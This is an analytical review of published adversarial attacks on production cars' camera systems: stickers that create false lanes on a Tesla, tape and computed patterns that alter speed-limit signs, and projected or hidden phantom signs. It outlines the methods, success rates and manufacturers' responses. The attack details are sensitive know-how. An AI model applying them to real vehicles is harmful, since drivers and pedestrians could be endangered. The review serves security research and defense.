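MIT Technology Review wrote that the stickers sent the car "careening" into the oncoming lane, but the lab's report doesn't give the car's speed, the number of runs, the success rate or the distance the car travelled on the wrong side. The experiment shows that a few stickers could cause this error at one intersection, but not how reliably they did so.

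Keen Lab says that neither the wiper attack nor the lane attacks require a rooted target car. However, the team needed root access for every test with uploaded images, including those that produced the 0.8204 rainy score and those with the three painted squares, and also used it to develop the television pattern. An attacker would need similar access to a car of their own. The report lists only one test car and does not describe testing the attacks on an unmodified car.

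### How Tesla and others responded

On lane recognition, Tesla replied that the researchers had "adjusted the physical environment", for example by placing tape on the road or altering lane lines. It called this "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so.

Tesla did not deny that the car had entered the oncoming lane. Its mention of altered lane lines fits the erasing experiment better than the intersection test, where the team added stickers and left the real lines unchanged. Tesla's main argument, about the driver, holds only if a supervising driver notices the error and corrects it in time. Researchers later examined this assumption with openpilot.

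Elon Musk praised Keen Lab's "solid work" in a Twitter post about the report as a whole. Deng points out in *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws* that the lab's parent company was a Tesla shareholder.

Outside observers differed on how much the lane result mattered. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems quoted by FreightWaves, largely agreed with Tesla, saying the findings might justify some improvements but did not amount to a bug. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the stickers an example of "machine learning's big problem" and added in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* (2019) that solving it would be much harder than many people believed. These views are compatible, because a weakness can be hard to fix without being a bug.

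### A systematic search for the best sticker

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper presented at USENIX Security, supplied some of the missing measurements. The researchers came from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Pennsylvania State University and Keen Lab itself, and they again used a Model S 75 with software 2018.6.1. The paper therefore continues the 2019 work more carefully but does not independently confirm it.

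Keen Lab's paper explains how the team found the lane-detection network's input and output inside Tesla's closed software. A file on the car showed how large the lane output should be, so the team looked for a block of graphics memory of exactly that size. The vision program handed work to the graphics processor at 75 places, and the team saved the block's contents after each one until a recognizable picture of lane lines appeared. To find out which of the three front cameras mattered, the researchers parked in front of an obvious line and covered the lenses in different combinations. Only the main camera affected the result.

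The biggest change from 2019 was in how the search represented an attack. A program that is free to alter pixels can produce patterns that nobody could put on a road. Jing and colleagues instead described every candidate as a marking on the ground, using eight quantities:

- its length, width and rotation;
- its distance ahead of the camera and to the side;
- the number of markings and the gap between them;
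- how much brighter they are than the road.

A standard camera model then calculated where each marking would appear in the image. If a point lies *X* meters to the side, *Y* meters up or down and *Z* meters ahead of the camera, its position in the image is

*u* = *F*ₓ*X*/*Z* + *c*ₓ and *v* = *c*ᵧ − *F*ᵧ*Y*/*Z*,

where *c*ₓ and *c*ᵧ give the center of the image and the team obtained *F*ₓ and *F*ᵧ by calibrating the camera. Dividing by *Z* makes distant markings look smaller. The team also corrected for lens distortion. Since the search worked in physical units throughout, its results could go straight onto the road as stickers.

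The best marking had to be obvious to the network but hard for a person to notice. The team therefore gave each candidate a score:

*S* = (visibility of the false lane) / (visibility of the marking)

The numerator sums the values of all lane pixels in the network's output, and the denominator sums the extra brightness over all pixels the marking covers. A faint marking that produces a strong lane scores high, and one that produces no lane scores zero. The denominator is only a rough substitute for human perception, because it does not account for contrast, shape or where a driver is looking.

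The researchers compared five search algorithms, each with 30 candidates and 30 rounds. All five found markings that worked, and particle swarm optimization reached the highest score. An artificial bee colony algorithm converged faster, but to much worse solutions.

The team also tested a simpler method, which was to shrink a large marking until the network stopped detecting it. This method adjusted width, then length, then distance, one centimeter at a time, and reached a score of 369.09 after 1,262 queries. Particle swarm optimization reached 449.70 in 87 queries because it could vary all three together.

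The researchers then tried five scenes, including an underground garage. The search produced a false lane in every one, but the scores varied widely. Clean, bright ground with nothing else in view gave 579.11, while dirty ground with other objects nearby gave only 107.64, because the marking has to be brighter to stand out against dirt.

Long, narrow markings did best, perhaps because they resemble real lane lines. The number of markings made little difference, but rotating them by 25 or 30 degrees clearly lowered the score.

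### The sequel's road tests

For the first road test, the team put down white stickers one centimeter wide and drove toward them, recording 60 frames of the network's lane output between 15 and 3 meters away. The false lane appeared in both bright and dark surroundings, and a single sticker was enough to produce it. Stickers at an angle produced a weaker lane, as they had in the uploaded images. The team stresses that its method works in daylight, unlike attacks that project an image onto the road.

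In the second test, the car again crossed an intersection with Autosteer on, averaging more than 40 km/h. Before the intersection, the software correctly identified the center line as the left edge of the lane. It then detected the false lane, and the car began to swerve. On the far side, the software mistook the center line for the right edge of the lane. The car ended up 5.1 meters off course, more than two and a half times its own width, and kept going in the oncoming lane. Nobody touched the controls during the maneuver.

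This gives a speed and a distance for the attack but still no success rate, because Jing and colleagues document one crossing in detail and do not report how many they attempted. They were also recording the camera image and lane output from inside the computer during the crossing, so this car was modified too.

The paper concludes that a driver could not respond in time because it puts the time for the 5.1-meter deviation at 0.918 seconds, shorter than typical reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds. It does not show how the 0.918 seconds was obtained, and the figure looks too short. A car that starts out pointing straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far in that time, which is more than the acceleration of gravity and beyond the grip of ordinary tires. The figure does match a car already moving sideways at half of its 40 km/h forward speed, but that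 leaves out the time needed to turn. The driver in this test probably had longer to react than the paper suggests, though perhaps not much longer.

The researchers acknowledge that their stickers cannot be invisible, since the camera has to detect them. A driver who knows about the attack and watches the road surface may notice them. The researchers argue that most drivers would not know about the attack, and that people tend to pay less attention when the car is steering.

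Tesla's reply to this paper was more direct than its public statement in 2019. According to the researchers, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior in Autosteer and emphasized that drivers must still pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

The paper proposes several defenses but does not test them. The lane detector could reject lines that are much thinner than real ones or that would require a sharp turn, and Tesla could add images of such stickers to its training data. The steering software could also use other evidence, such as oncoming vehicles or a satellite position showing the car on the wrong side of the road. If a line looked abnormal, the car could warn the driver and hand back control. A minimum line width would be the simplest defense to add, but it could make the detector worse at following worn lines.

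### The objection about missing lane lines

Sato, Shen and colleagues, who were attacking openpilot, made the main scientific criticism of the 2019 experiment in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020). They objected that Keen Lab had put its stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, which is outside the operational design domain of a lane-keeping system, and that it had not generated the stickers systematically.

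*Too Good to Be Safe* answers the second objection but not the first. The car again made its false turn at an intersection. In all five scenes used for the search, the network had detected no line on the relevant side before the researchers added one. Making the network detect a line where none exists is probably easier than making it disregard a real one, so neither study shows that small stickers could make a Tesla leave a clearly marked lane.

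The objection narrows the finding but does not remove the danger. Drivers reach intersections with the system on, and in both experiments Autosteer kept steering after the lane lines ended. A design domain protects the driver only if the car detects that it has left the domain and hands back control, or if the driver takes over without being asked.

*WIP* (Sato and Chen, 2022), a workshop paper, repeated the objection and then tested drawn lines on marked highways in simulation. It used four publicly available lane detectors and recordings of 20 real highway drives, and attacked each drive once to the left and once to the right. A search using only each detector's output set the line's position and width. openpilot's steering software then drove a simulated car according to the detected lanes. An attack succeeded if it moved the car more than 0.735 meters in the intended direction within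 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the edge of a typical highway lane.

| Detector | How it finds lanes | Strayed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Adjusts straight template lines | 20% | 90% |
| UltraFast | Picks one point per image row for each line | 25% | 83% |
| SCNN | Classifies every pixel | 30% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Fits a curve | 5% | 30% |

Tesla's 2018 detector classified every pixel, like SCNN, and openpilot's fitted curves, like PolyLaneNet. These two approaches were less affected by drawn lines than the others, and Sato and Chen thought the companies had more likely chosen them through careful design than by coincidence. But they did not test Tesla's network, and two detectors of the same general type can behave very differently after training on different data. The simulation was also rough. Cars using three of the four detectors strayed from the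 human driver's path in at least a fifth of cases without any attack.

Still, the results suggest that real lane lines may not be enough protection. With SCNN, a drawn line moved the simulated car in more than half of the cases, even though the highway was properly marked. An attack on a marked road may only need a more visible line than the ones Keen Lab used.

*Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes an attack that creates a false lane line by blocking part of the sunlight so that a bright strip falls on the road. A 20-meter strip sent the vehicle off the road in every case at speeds above 10 mph, but causing a collision took a strip of at least 30 meters. An attacker wouldn't have to stick anything to the road, but would need a sunny day and a large object in the right place.

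### No retest on later Tesla software

The Tesla results still apply only to version 2018.6.1. Jing's doctoral thesis, *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (2025), repeats the experiments from the conference paper without adding a newer software version. It still lists openpilot, other driving systems and changes to real lane lines as future work. No published study appears to have repeated the sticker test on later Tesla software.

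Tesla has since moved to end-to-end driving, so the old result does not show how its current software would respond to the stickers. Researchers could repeat the crossing test with an unmodified car, some stickers and a closed road. Without access to the network's output, though, they would have to find effective sticker positions by trial and error, a slow process that Jing and colleagues designed their search to avoid.

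## Altered traffic signs on production cars

Many cars use the windshield camera to recognize traffic signs as well as lane lines. They show the detected sign on the dashboard, and some can also pass a speed limit to the cruise control. In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign caused the camera in 2016 Teslas to misread the limit as 85 mph. The cruise control then began to accelerate the car.

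Researchers call this a misclassification attack, as distinct from a hiding or appearing attack. The car detected a real sign, but the software took it for a different one.

### From a webcam to a Tesla

McAfee's researchers spent 18 months on the project. They began by repeating published attacks on image classifiers, which assign a whole picture to one category. They first altered digital photographs, then put printed stickers on signs in front of a webcam. One set of stickers made their classifier label a stop sign as "Added Lane".

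Cars of the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team switched to speed limit signs. Its classifier recognized a plain 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence, and still classified the sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or put stickers on it in random places. Stickers in carefully chosen positions made the classifier label it a 45 mph sign, and this attack also worked on three widely used public networks.

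The team then tried a transfer attack on a closed commercial product. Colleagues provided a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera and an EyeQ3 chip. The researchers put four stickers on the sign, in the only positions that had confused the webcam. The attack worked almost immediately, and the car's display showed 85. They removed stickers to see when the attack would fail, but it still worked with a single two-inch piece of electrical tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

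The carefully designed stickers may have been unnecessary. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8, so the tape perhaps exploited an ordinary similarity between two digits rather than an obscure weakness in a neural network.

The misreading could change the car's speed, which made it more serious than a wrong number on the display. The researchers found a discussion on an owners' forum of whether Tesla's cruise control could take its speed from road signs, and Tesla's release notes suggested that it could. Speed Assist, a feature introduced in 2014, let the driver set the cruise speed to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. When the researchers did this after the camera had misread the taped sign, the car started to accelerate toward 85.

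According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the team tested a Model X 125 times over four days with different sticker arrangements. The single strip worked in 25 of 43 tests (58%). Whenever the camera misread the sign, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed.

The car did not reach 85 mph in the published demonstration because the driver braked at about 50. The driver had to double-tap the lever after the car misread the sign. McAfee told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake. Stumpf (2020) adds in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the cruise control still kept its distance from any car ahead, so the tape could not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

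### Mobileye's objection and newer cameras

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on September 27, 2019, and Mobileye on October 3. Both companies expressed interest, but neither announced a plan to fix cars already on the road. Tesla acknowledged the finding but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). Owners could not upgrade those cars to the newer hardware.

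Mobileye objected that a person could also read the altered sign as 85, and did not consider tricking the camera this way an attack. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, it added that regulators determine the fonts on traffic signs and that it had designed this system to support human drivers. It said autonomous vehicles would also check the camera against other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

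The objection has some merit, since the tape does make the digit look more like an 8. However, McAfee reported that many people who looked at the sign did not realize it had been altered. Neither company published a test with drivers. Even a driver who misread the digit would probably find an 85 mph limit strange on a road where everyone is driving at 35. The Tesla's software apparently did not check whether the limit was plausible, although comparing the reading with a map or the previous limit might have caught the error.

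McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera. The camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee described this testing as very limited. Mobileye said its more recent versions handled such cases. This is reasonable evidence that this trick no longer worked, but the researchers do not report looking for a new one that would fool the newer camera. They could not repeat the test on the newest Teslas, which no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to recognize traffic signs.

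Tesla installed the EyeQ3 from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that around 50,000 of its cars were vulnerable. Audi, Mazda and Nissan used the same chip, but he found no sign that anyone had tested their cars. Another manufacturer might use the camera's reading only for display, in which case the same error would not change the car's speed.

### Signs designed on a computer

Engineers at Harman, a car electronics supplier, had already fooled a production car's sign recognition in 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes their method, a transfer attack that was more systematic than using tape. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs and calculated altered signs that fooled those classifiers. They then printed the altered signs and drove the car past them.

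The main difficulty is that a printed sign never looks the same twice. Its size, angle and brightness change as the car approaches, and a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Harman's engineers used a technique called *expectation over transformation*, which searches for a pattern that works on average across many simulated views. In simplified form, the program looks for the alteration *ε* that minimizes

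average over *t* of *L*(*t*(*x* + *ε*)) + a penalty for the size of *ε*

Here *x* is the original sign and *t* is a random change of perspective, size and brightness. *L* is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The program generated new random views at every step, so the pattern could not overfit to a fixed set of views.

Harman's engineers also restricted the alterations to shades of gray, because a red dot on a black-and-white sign would look like vandalism, while gray smudges might pass for wear or sun damage. They initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to an unknown system, but they report that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

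*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) extended this approach to object detectors, which must find a sign in the whole scene before classifying it. Its attacks, including one that hid the sign altogether, worked on a new 2021 car, but each was tried only once on the car. The tests by Harman and McAfee were also limited to one car or one type of camera, so none of this work could show whether published sign attacks threaten cars in general.

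### Three published attacks on four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues studied traffic sign recognition in commercial cars in a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred to an unknown model in physical tests. These were RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*.

None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt all three attacks from the papers with advice from the original researchers. It then compared the success rates with the published ones under similar conditions. RP2 reached 60.5% (63.5% in the original paper), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%). The rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals or stronger, at least on the models the originals were designed for.

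The team designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which served as *surrogate models*. YOLO v5 finds and classifies objects in a single stage, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Using both improved the chance that one would resemble the detector the carmaker had installed.

The test covered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Car 1 displayed only stop signs, Car 2 displayed both types, and Cars 3 and 4 displayed only speed limits, which left five recognition functions to attack. The team tested three attacks on each function, using two surrogate models per attack, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times.

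The team made its 5 mph rooftop passes on sunny afternoons and measured the light during each one. Each pass began about 50 meters from the sign, beyond the car's normal detection range. A hiding attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or upon passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 control passes.

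Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from Car 2. They were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5. Each succeeded in all three passes, and the other 28 failed in all three.

In the original papers, the attacks transferred to other models with success rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. The 6.67% measures something slightly different, because the original researchers mostly counted individual images while Wang's team counted combinations that worked on a car. Even so, the published rates were a poor guide to how the attacks would perform on production cars. FTE had the highest rate and had once fooled a real car, but it failed on every car Wang's team tested.

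Car 2's stop-sign detection was more vulnerable to these two attacks than the academic models in the original papers. The researchers suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the car may still have used an older network because new designs take years to reach production. They could not test either explanation from outside. They informed all four manufacturers of the results.

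The two successful attacks each worked on Car 2 only when designed on a particular surrogate model, Faster R-CNN for RP2 and YOLO v5 for SIB. An attacker would have needed a similar car to find out which version to use.

### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues thought the sign memory they found in three of the four cars might partly explain the low success rate. To test for this memory, they parked each car, held up an ordinary sign beside the road ahead for one or three seconds, then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. The display would change there only if the car had stored the sign and its position. A speed limit would appear, or a displayed stop sign would disappear.

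Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every version of the test. Car 1 never did, even after three seconds of exposure and the shortest wait.

The team calls this *spatial memorization* because the system clears a sign from memory based on the car's position rather than elapsed time. Ordinary object tracking also bridges gaps between detections, but usually for three seconds at most. The design makes sense for drivers because a truck may block the view of a stop sign just before the intersection, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onward.

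A simplified example gives an idea of how much this matters to an attacker. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a single detection is enough to store it. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has to work at all ten:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So an attack with a 90% success rate on single images hides the sign from the car only about 35% of the time.

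Now take a poster that the software mistakes for a sign only 10% of the time. The attack fails overall only if it fails at every chance, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰. The probability that it works at least once is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In a test on single images, the poster looks nine times weaker than the hiding attack, but it is almost twice as likely to succeed against the car.

In practice, the chances are not independent, because a sticker that hides a sign at 20 meters will probably also hide it at 19. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would keep its 90% success rate and the poster would stay at 10%. Actual results should fall between this case and full independence, but memory never helps a hiding attack.

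### Scoring old attacks again

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas so that researchers without access to cars could estimate how an attack would fare against a car with sign memory. Let *d* be the distance at which the detector normally detects the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest time the car needs to store the sign. The car travels *vt* in time *t*, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign during its approach.

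Researchers usually divide the approach into *n* equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate *fᵢ* in each. Since each stretch contains *d*/(*nvt*) chances, the system-level success rates are

SysHA = ∏ *fᵢ*^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for a hiding attack

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*)) for an appearing attack

where ∏ means multiplying together the values for all *n* stretches. If every stretch contains one chance, the first formula multiplies all the success rates, as in the example above, and the second subtracts the probability of failing everywhere from 1.

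The gap widens quickly as the number of chances grows. If both kinds of attack work half the time at each chance, with two chances the appearing attack succeeds 75% of the time and the hiding attack 25%. With five chances, the figures are about 97% and 3%.

The team reprinted the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors on a stop sign at distances of up to 30 meters. It scored each attack by the share of frames in which it hid the sign and by SysHA, first on the model the original researchers had used to design the attack (white-box), then on six other models (transfer).

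| Attack | White-box, share of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, share of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box results, an attack with a high average success rate can still be nearly useless if it fails at certain distances. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 meters but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, where the car would almost certainly detect and store it. FTE had a similar gap between 15 and 20 meters, where its success rate was 3.1%.

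Including memory also reversed the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing attacks. In the white-box test, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1%. With memory included, the hiding attack fell to 45.1% and the appearing attack rose to 87.6%. On the six other models, the system-level scores were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

Some refinements also help much less at the system level. The SIB researchers placed one pattern inside another so that a fake sign would work both near and far. When Wang's team added this to RP2's appearing attack, the average success rate over frames rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the system-level score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster was already almost certain to fool the car at some point.

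The formulas depend heavily on *t*, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parking test shows only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values from 0.05 seconds, roughly one camera frame, to one second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph and a detection distance of 30 meters, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would succeed overall about 79% of the time if the car needed a full second to store a sign, but less than 1% of the time if it needed only one frame. The scores in the table are therefore better for comparing attacks than for predicting how a particular car will behave.

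Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the rooftop. Car 1 had no memory of stop signs that the team could detect, yet it displayed the sign in all 18 attack passes. Car 2 did remember stop signs, but two attacks still succeeded against it, so they must have kept the sign hidden for the entire approach, about 20 seconds. Differences between the cars' networks and the surrogate models probably mattered as much as memory, if not more.

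### What three slow passes can establish

With only three passes per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every pass in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations may have a moderate success rate. Wang and colleagues reply that each pass contains many opportunities for detection and that no combination gave mixed results. Testing fourteen signs with three passes each took more than two hours per car. Thirty passes per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

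The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The team's formula gives a slower car more chances to detect a sign. If storing a sign takes half a second and the detector picks it up at 30 meters, a hiding attack that works on 90% of those chances succeeds overall about 62% of the time at 30 mph, but only about 6% at 5 mph. Motion blur would also be worse at road speed and could hurt either the detector or the attack. The 6.67% rate comes from slow passes in bright sun, and the rate in traffic could well be higher.

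The team withheld the names of the cars it tested as part of its agreement with the manufacturers, but it says they were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Readers cannot tell which one was Car 2, so owners do not know whether the result applies to their car, and other researchers cannot check whether an update has fixed the problem.

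Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That minimum is too high because it counts the total sales of all five brands, although the team tested one model each from four of them. A brand may use different cameras or software in different models.

Since the researchers observed only the display, hiding a sign from Car 2 may have caused only a missing warning. The signs on the roof were temporary and no map could have included them, so maps cannot explain why the attacks failed. On a public road, a car that also used map data might have a record of a stop sign that its camera missed.

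UC Irvine's publicity (2025) gave a more alarming impression. It announced "consumer driverless vehicle safety deficiencies" and emphasized how cheap and easy sticker attacks were, but the cars were ordinary models with driver assistance, and the attacks had failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. It also mentions cars detecting signs that do not exist, although the rooftop attacks only tried to hide signs. Wang's team used printed posters and public detectors to assess appearing attacks.

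### Pictures that cars mistake for signs

If the analysis of memory is right, appearing attacks should work much better against production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported such a result in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two members of the rooftop team, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, worked on the study, so it continues that team's work and is not an independent check.

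An attacker could carry out an appearing attack without touching a real sign, by putting the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, or by projecting it, as researchers have done with phantom signs. But the picture has to make the car detect a traffic sign without looking like one to people, since otherwise it is just a fake sign.

Ma's team used a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. Their method, DiffSign, repeatedly adjusts the picture to increase a public detector's confidence that it shows the chosen sign. It also penalizes features that would let a person recognize the sign, such as the word "STOP". The attacker can specify a style, such as a cartoon panda, so that the result resembles street art or a logo. Generating one picture took 27 minutes.

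The approach works because people and detectors rely on different features. The team removed features of a stop sign one at a time. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of human participants recognized the sign, but the detector still recognized it in 82% of images. The detector depended more on shape, and its rate fell to 62% without the octagon.

The researchers tested two production cars from leading brands, which they did not name. The pictures imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" sign, and stood either directly ahead of the car or to one side. A driver made ten passes for each arrangement while an observer in the back seat watched the display. After each pass, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so one success could not count twice. The display showed the false sign in 97% of passes.

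This rate is far higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, and the formulas predict a difference in that direction. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to memory, because the two studies used different attacks and perhaps different cars. Ma and colleagues did not report testing an older or simpler poster on the same two cars, which would have shown whether their more elaborate method was necessary. By Wang's formula, the 2019 SIB poster would already have a 64.2% chance of success against an unfamiliar system.

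The disguise was only partly successful. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find it odd, even without knowing its purpose.

This study also recorded only what appeared on the car's display. To estimate the effect on driving, it used a simulator, where the DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and the older attacks never did. SIB's picture fooled the detector only at short range, too late to influence the simulated car. This exposes a weakness in SysAA, which counts a false detection at any distance as a success. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which takes effect once the car has passed the sign, but a false stop sign detected only at the last moment may not affect the car's driving.

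### When one sign turns into another

Neither of these studies tested production cars against misclassification attacks like McAfee's tape. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of memory would depend on which reading a car keeps when it reads the same sign differently at different distances. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces the first, a speed-limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

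*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display, made of rotating LEDs, that an attacker places in front of a real sign. People cannot see infrared light, but some cameras detect it. In tests with two standard image classifiers at distances of 5 to 20 meters, the display caused a 30 km/h sign to be misclassified, sometimes as a 70 km/h limit and sometimes as a "no vehicles" sign. With the LEDs switched off, both classifiers identified the sign correctly at every distance. A carmaker could probably weaken this attack with a better infrared filter in front of the camera, but the filter would not help against tape on a sign.

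## Projected images and emergency lights

An attacker can also mislead a driving camera with light alone, which leaves no tape or stickers behind. Starting in 2019, a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected signs, people and lane lines in front of cars, and later hid a stop sign in a video advertisement. The group uses the term *phantom* for a projected or displayed picture that has no depth but that a driving system treats as a real object. Phantoms are appearing attacks, so one brief detection can be enough to fool a car that remembers signs.

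### A speed limit projected from a drone

The group first targeted the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera that owners can add to their cars and that only gives warnings. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) tested how it responded to projected traffic signs. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues followed with a workshop paper in 2021, *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*.

The researchers put the unit in a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h toward a white screen with a sign projected on it. The unit missed signs less than 16 cm across but detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 meters away. The team made 20 drives in each hour of the day. The attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night, when sunlight did not wash out the projection. A sign had to stay on the screen for only 100 milliseconds.

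The unit accepted speed-limit signs in the wrong colors, even black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a star and an arrow. The team also projected unusual or nonexistent speed limits and concluded that the system did not ignore them. The results only partly support that conclusion, because the unit displayed nothing for 15 of the 21 numbers. It read most of the others as a nearby real limit, such as 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, but it read both 180 and 190 as 110.

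In the final test, Nassi and colleagues used a projector mounted on a drone to display a 90 km/h sign on a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye display in the passing car showed 90 km/h.

### A Tesla brakes for a projected person

A phantom can slow down a car that controls its own speed. The team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X with Autopilot hardware 2.5 toward it, with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph by itself.

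Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reported that the team used several projectors costing $200 to $300, one of which produced only 100 lumens. An assistant held the projector because local law restricted drones near roads.

A drop of 4 mph is modest, but some press accounts made it sound more dramatic. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an October 2020 WIRED article, described the car as stopping for the pedestrian. Unexpected braking on a busy highway could cause a rear-end collision, but an 18 mph test on an empty road doesn't show how hard the car would brake at highway speed.

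The team also projected false lane lines, and the Model X swerved to follow them until the driver braked and took over. Ars Technica thought the car had mostly responded reasonably and the driver had done the right thing. But the driver was taking part in an experiment and had good reason to expect trouble.

### A stop sign inside an advertisement

A driver can easily notice a pedestrian projected on the road, so the researchers looked for the briefest projection that would still fool the driving system. They called this a *split-second phantom attack*.

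They placed a white screen two meters in front of a Model X and projected 24 videos of a stop sign onto it at 24 frames per second. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame, about 41 milliseconds, in each second. In the next it appeared for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The sign appeared at a different point in each second so that the result would not depend on when the car's camera took a picture.

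The car detected every sign that appeared for longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. Each video contained one appearance fewer than the video before it. If the team played each video once, the 100% detection rate at each of these durations is based on 14 appearances or fewer, but these durations together include more than 100.

The road test used a Model X with the newer hardware 3. The researchers downloaded a McDonald's advertisement, added a stop sign to its upper left corner for half a second, and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road. *Demo*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reports that Autopilot detected the sign and immediately stopped the car in the road. The team also wrote a program to find the parts of a video where viewers are least likely to notice an added sign.

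The group has published two different durations for this test. The *Demo* paper gives 500 milliseconds, while the headline of the project page, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues' *Phantom of the ADAS*, gives 125. The team's full account agrees with the longer figure, and the Tesla needed far longer than 125 milliseconds to detect a sign reliably. WIRED attributed 125 milliseconds to the Mobileye unit and 420 to the Tesla, so the project page almost certainly gives the Mobileye figure for the Tesla by mistake.

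Even the longer figure is slightly uncertain. The *Demo* paper describes the 500 milliseconds as nine consecutive frames, which would require a video at 18 frames per second. At the more usual 24, nine frames last 375 milliseconds.

The *Demo* paper describes one successful run. It does not report the car's speed or what happened when the advertisement played without the stop sign. The car could have stopped for the television itself, which stood in the middle of the road, but the dashboard displayed a stop sign, so the phantom is the most likely cause. The researchers told WIRED that the method could easily be adapted to a highway billboard, but a billboard stands beside the road and drivers pass it much faster.

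Later research examined phantoms that need neither a projector nor a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022), from the same group, describes an attacker who breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed, without ever having to visit the road. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic pictures, which are flat but look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. In the driving simulator CARLA, these pictures succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy weather once the car was 7 to 8 meters away, and 50% to 100% of the time in evening and night scenes. These simulation results show that the attack can work in daylight, but not that it would fool a production car.

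### Why a phantom is not an ordinary bug

Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs." The code works as intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. An object detector learns to match outlines, edges and colors from training images of real signs and real people. Unless those images also include projected signs labeled as fakes, the detector isn't trained to distinguish them from real ones.

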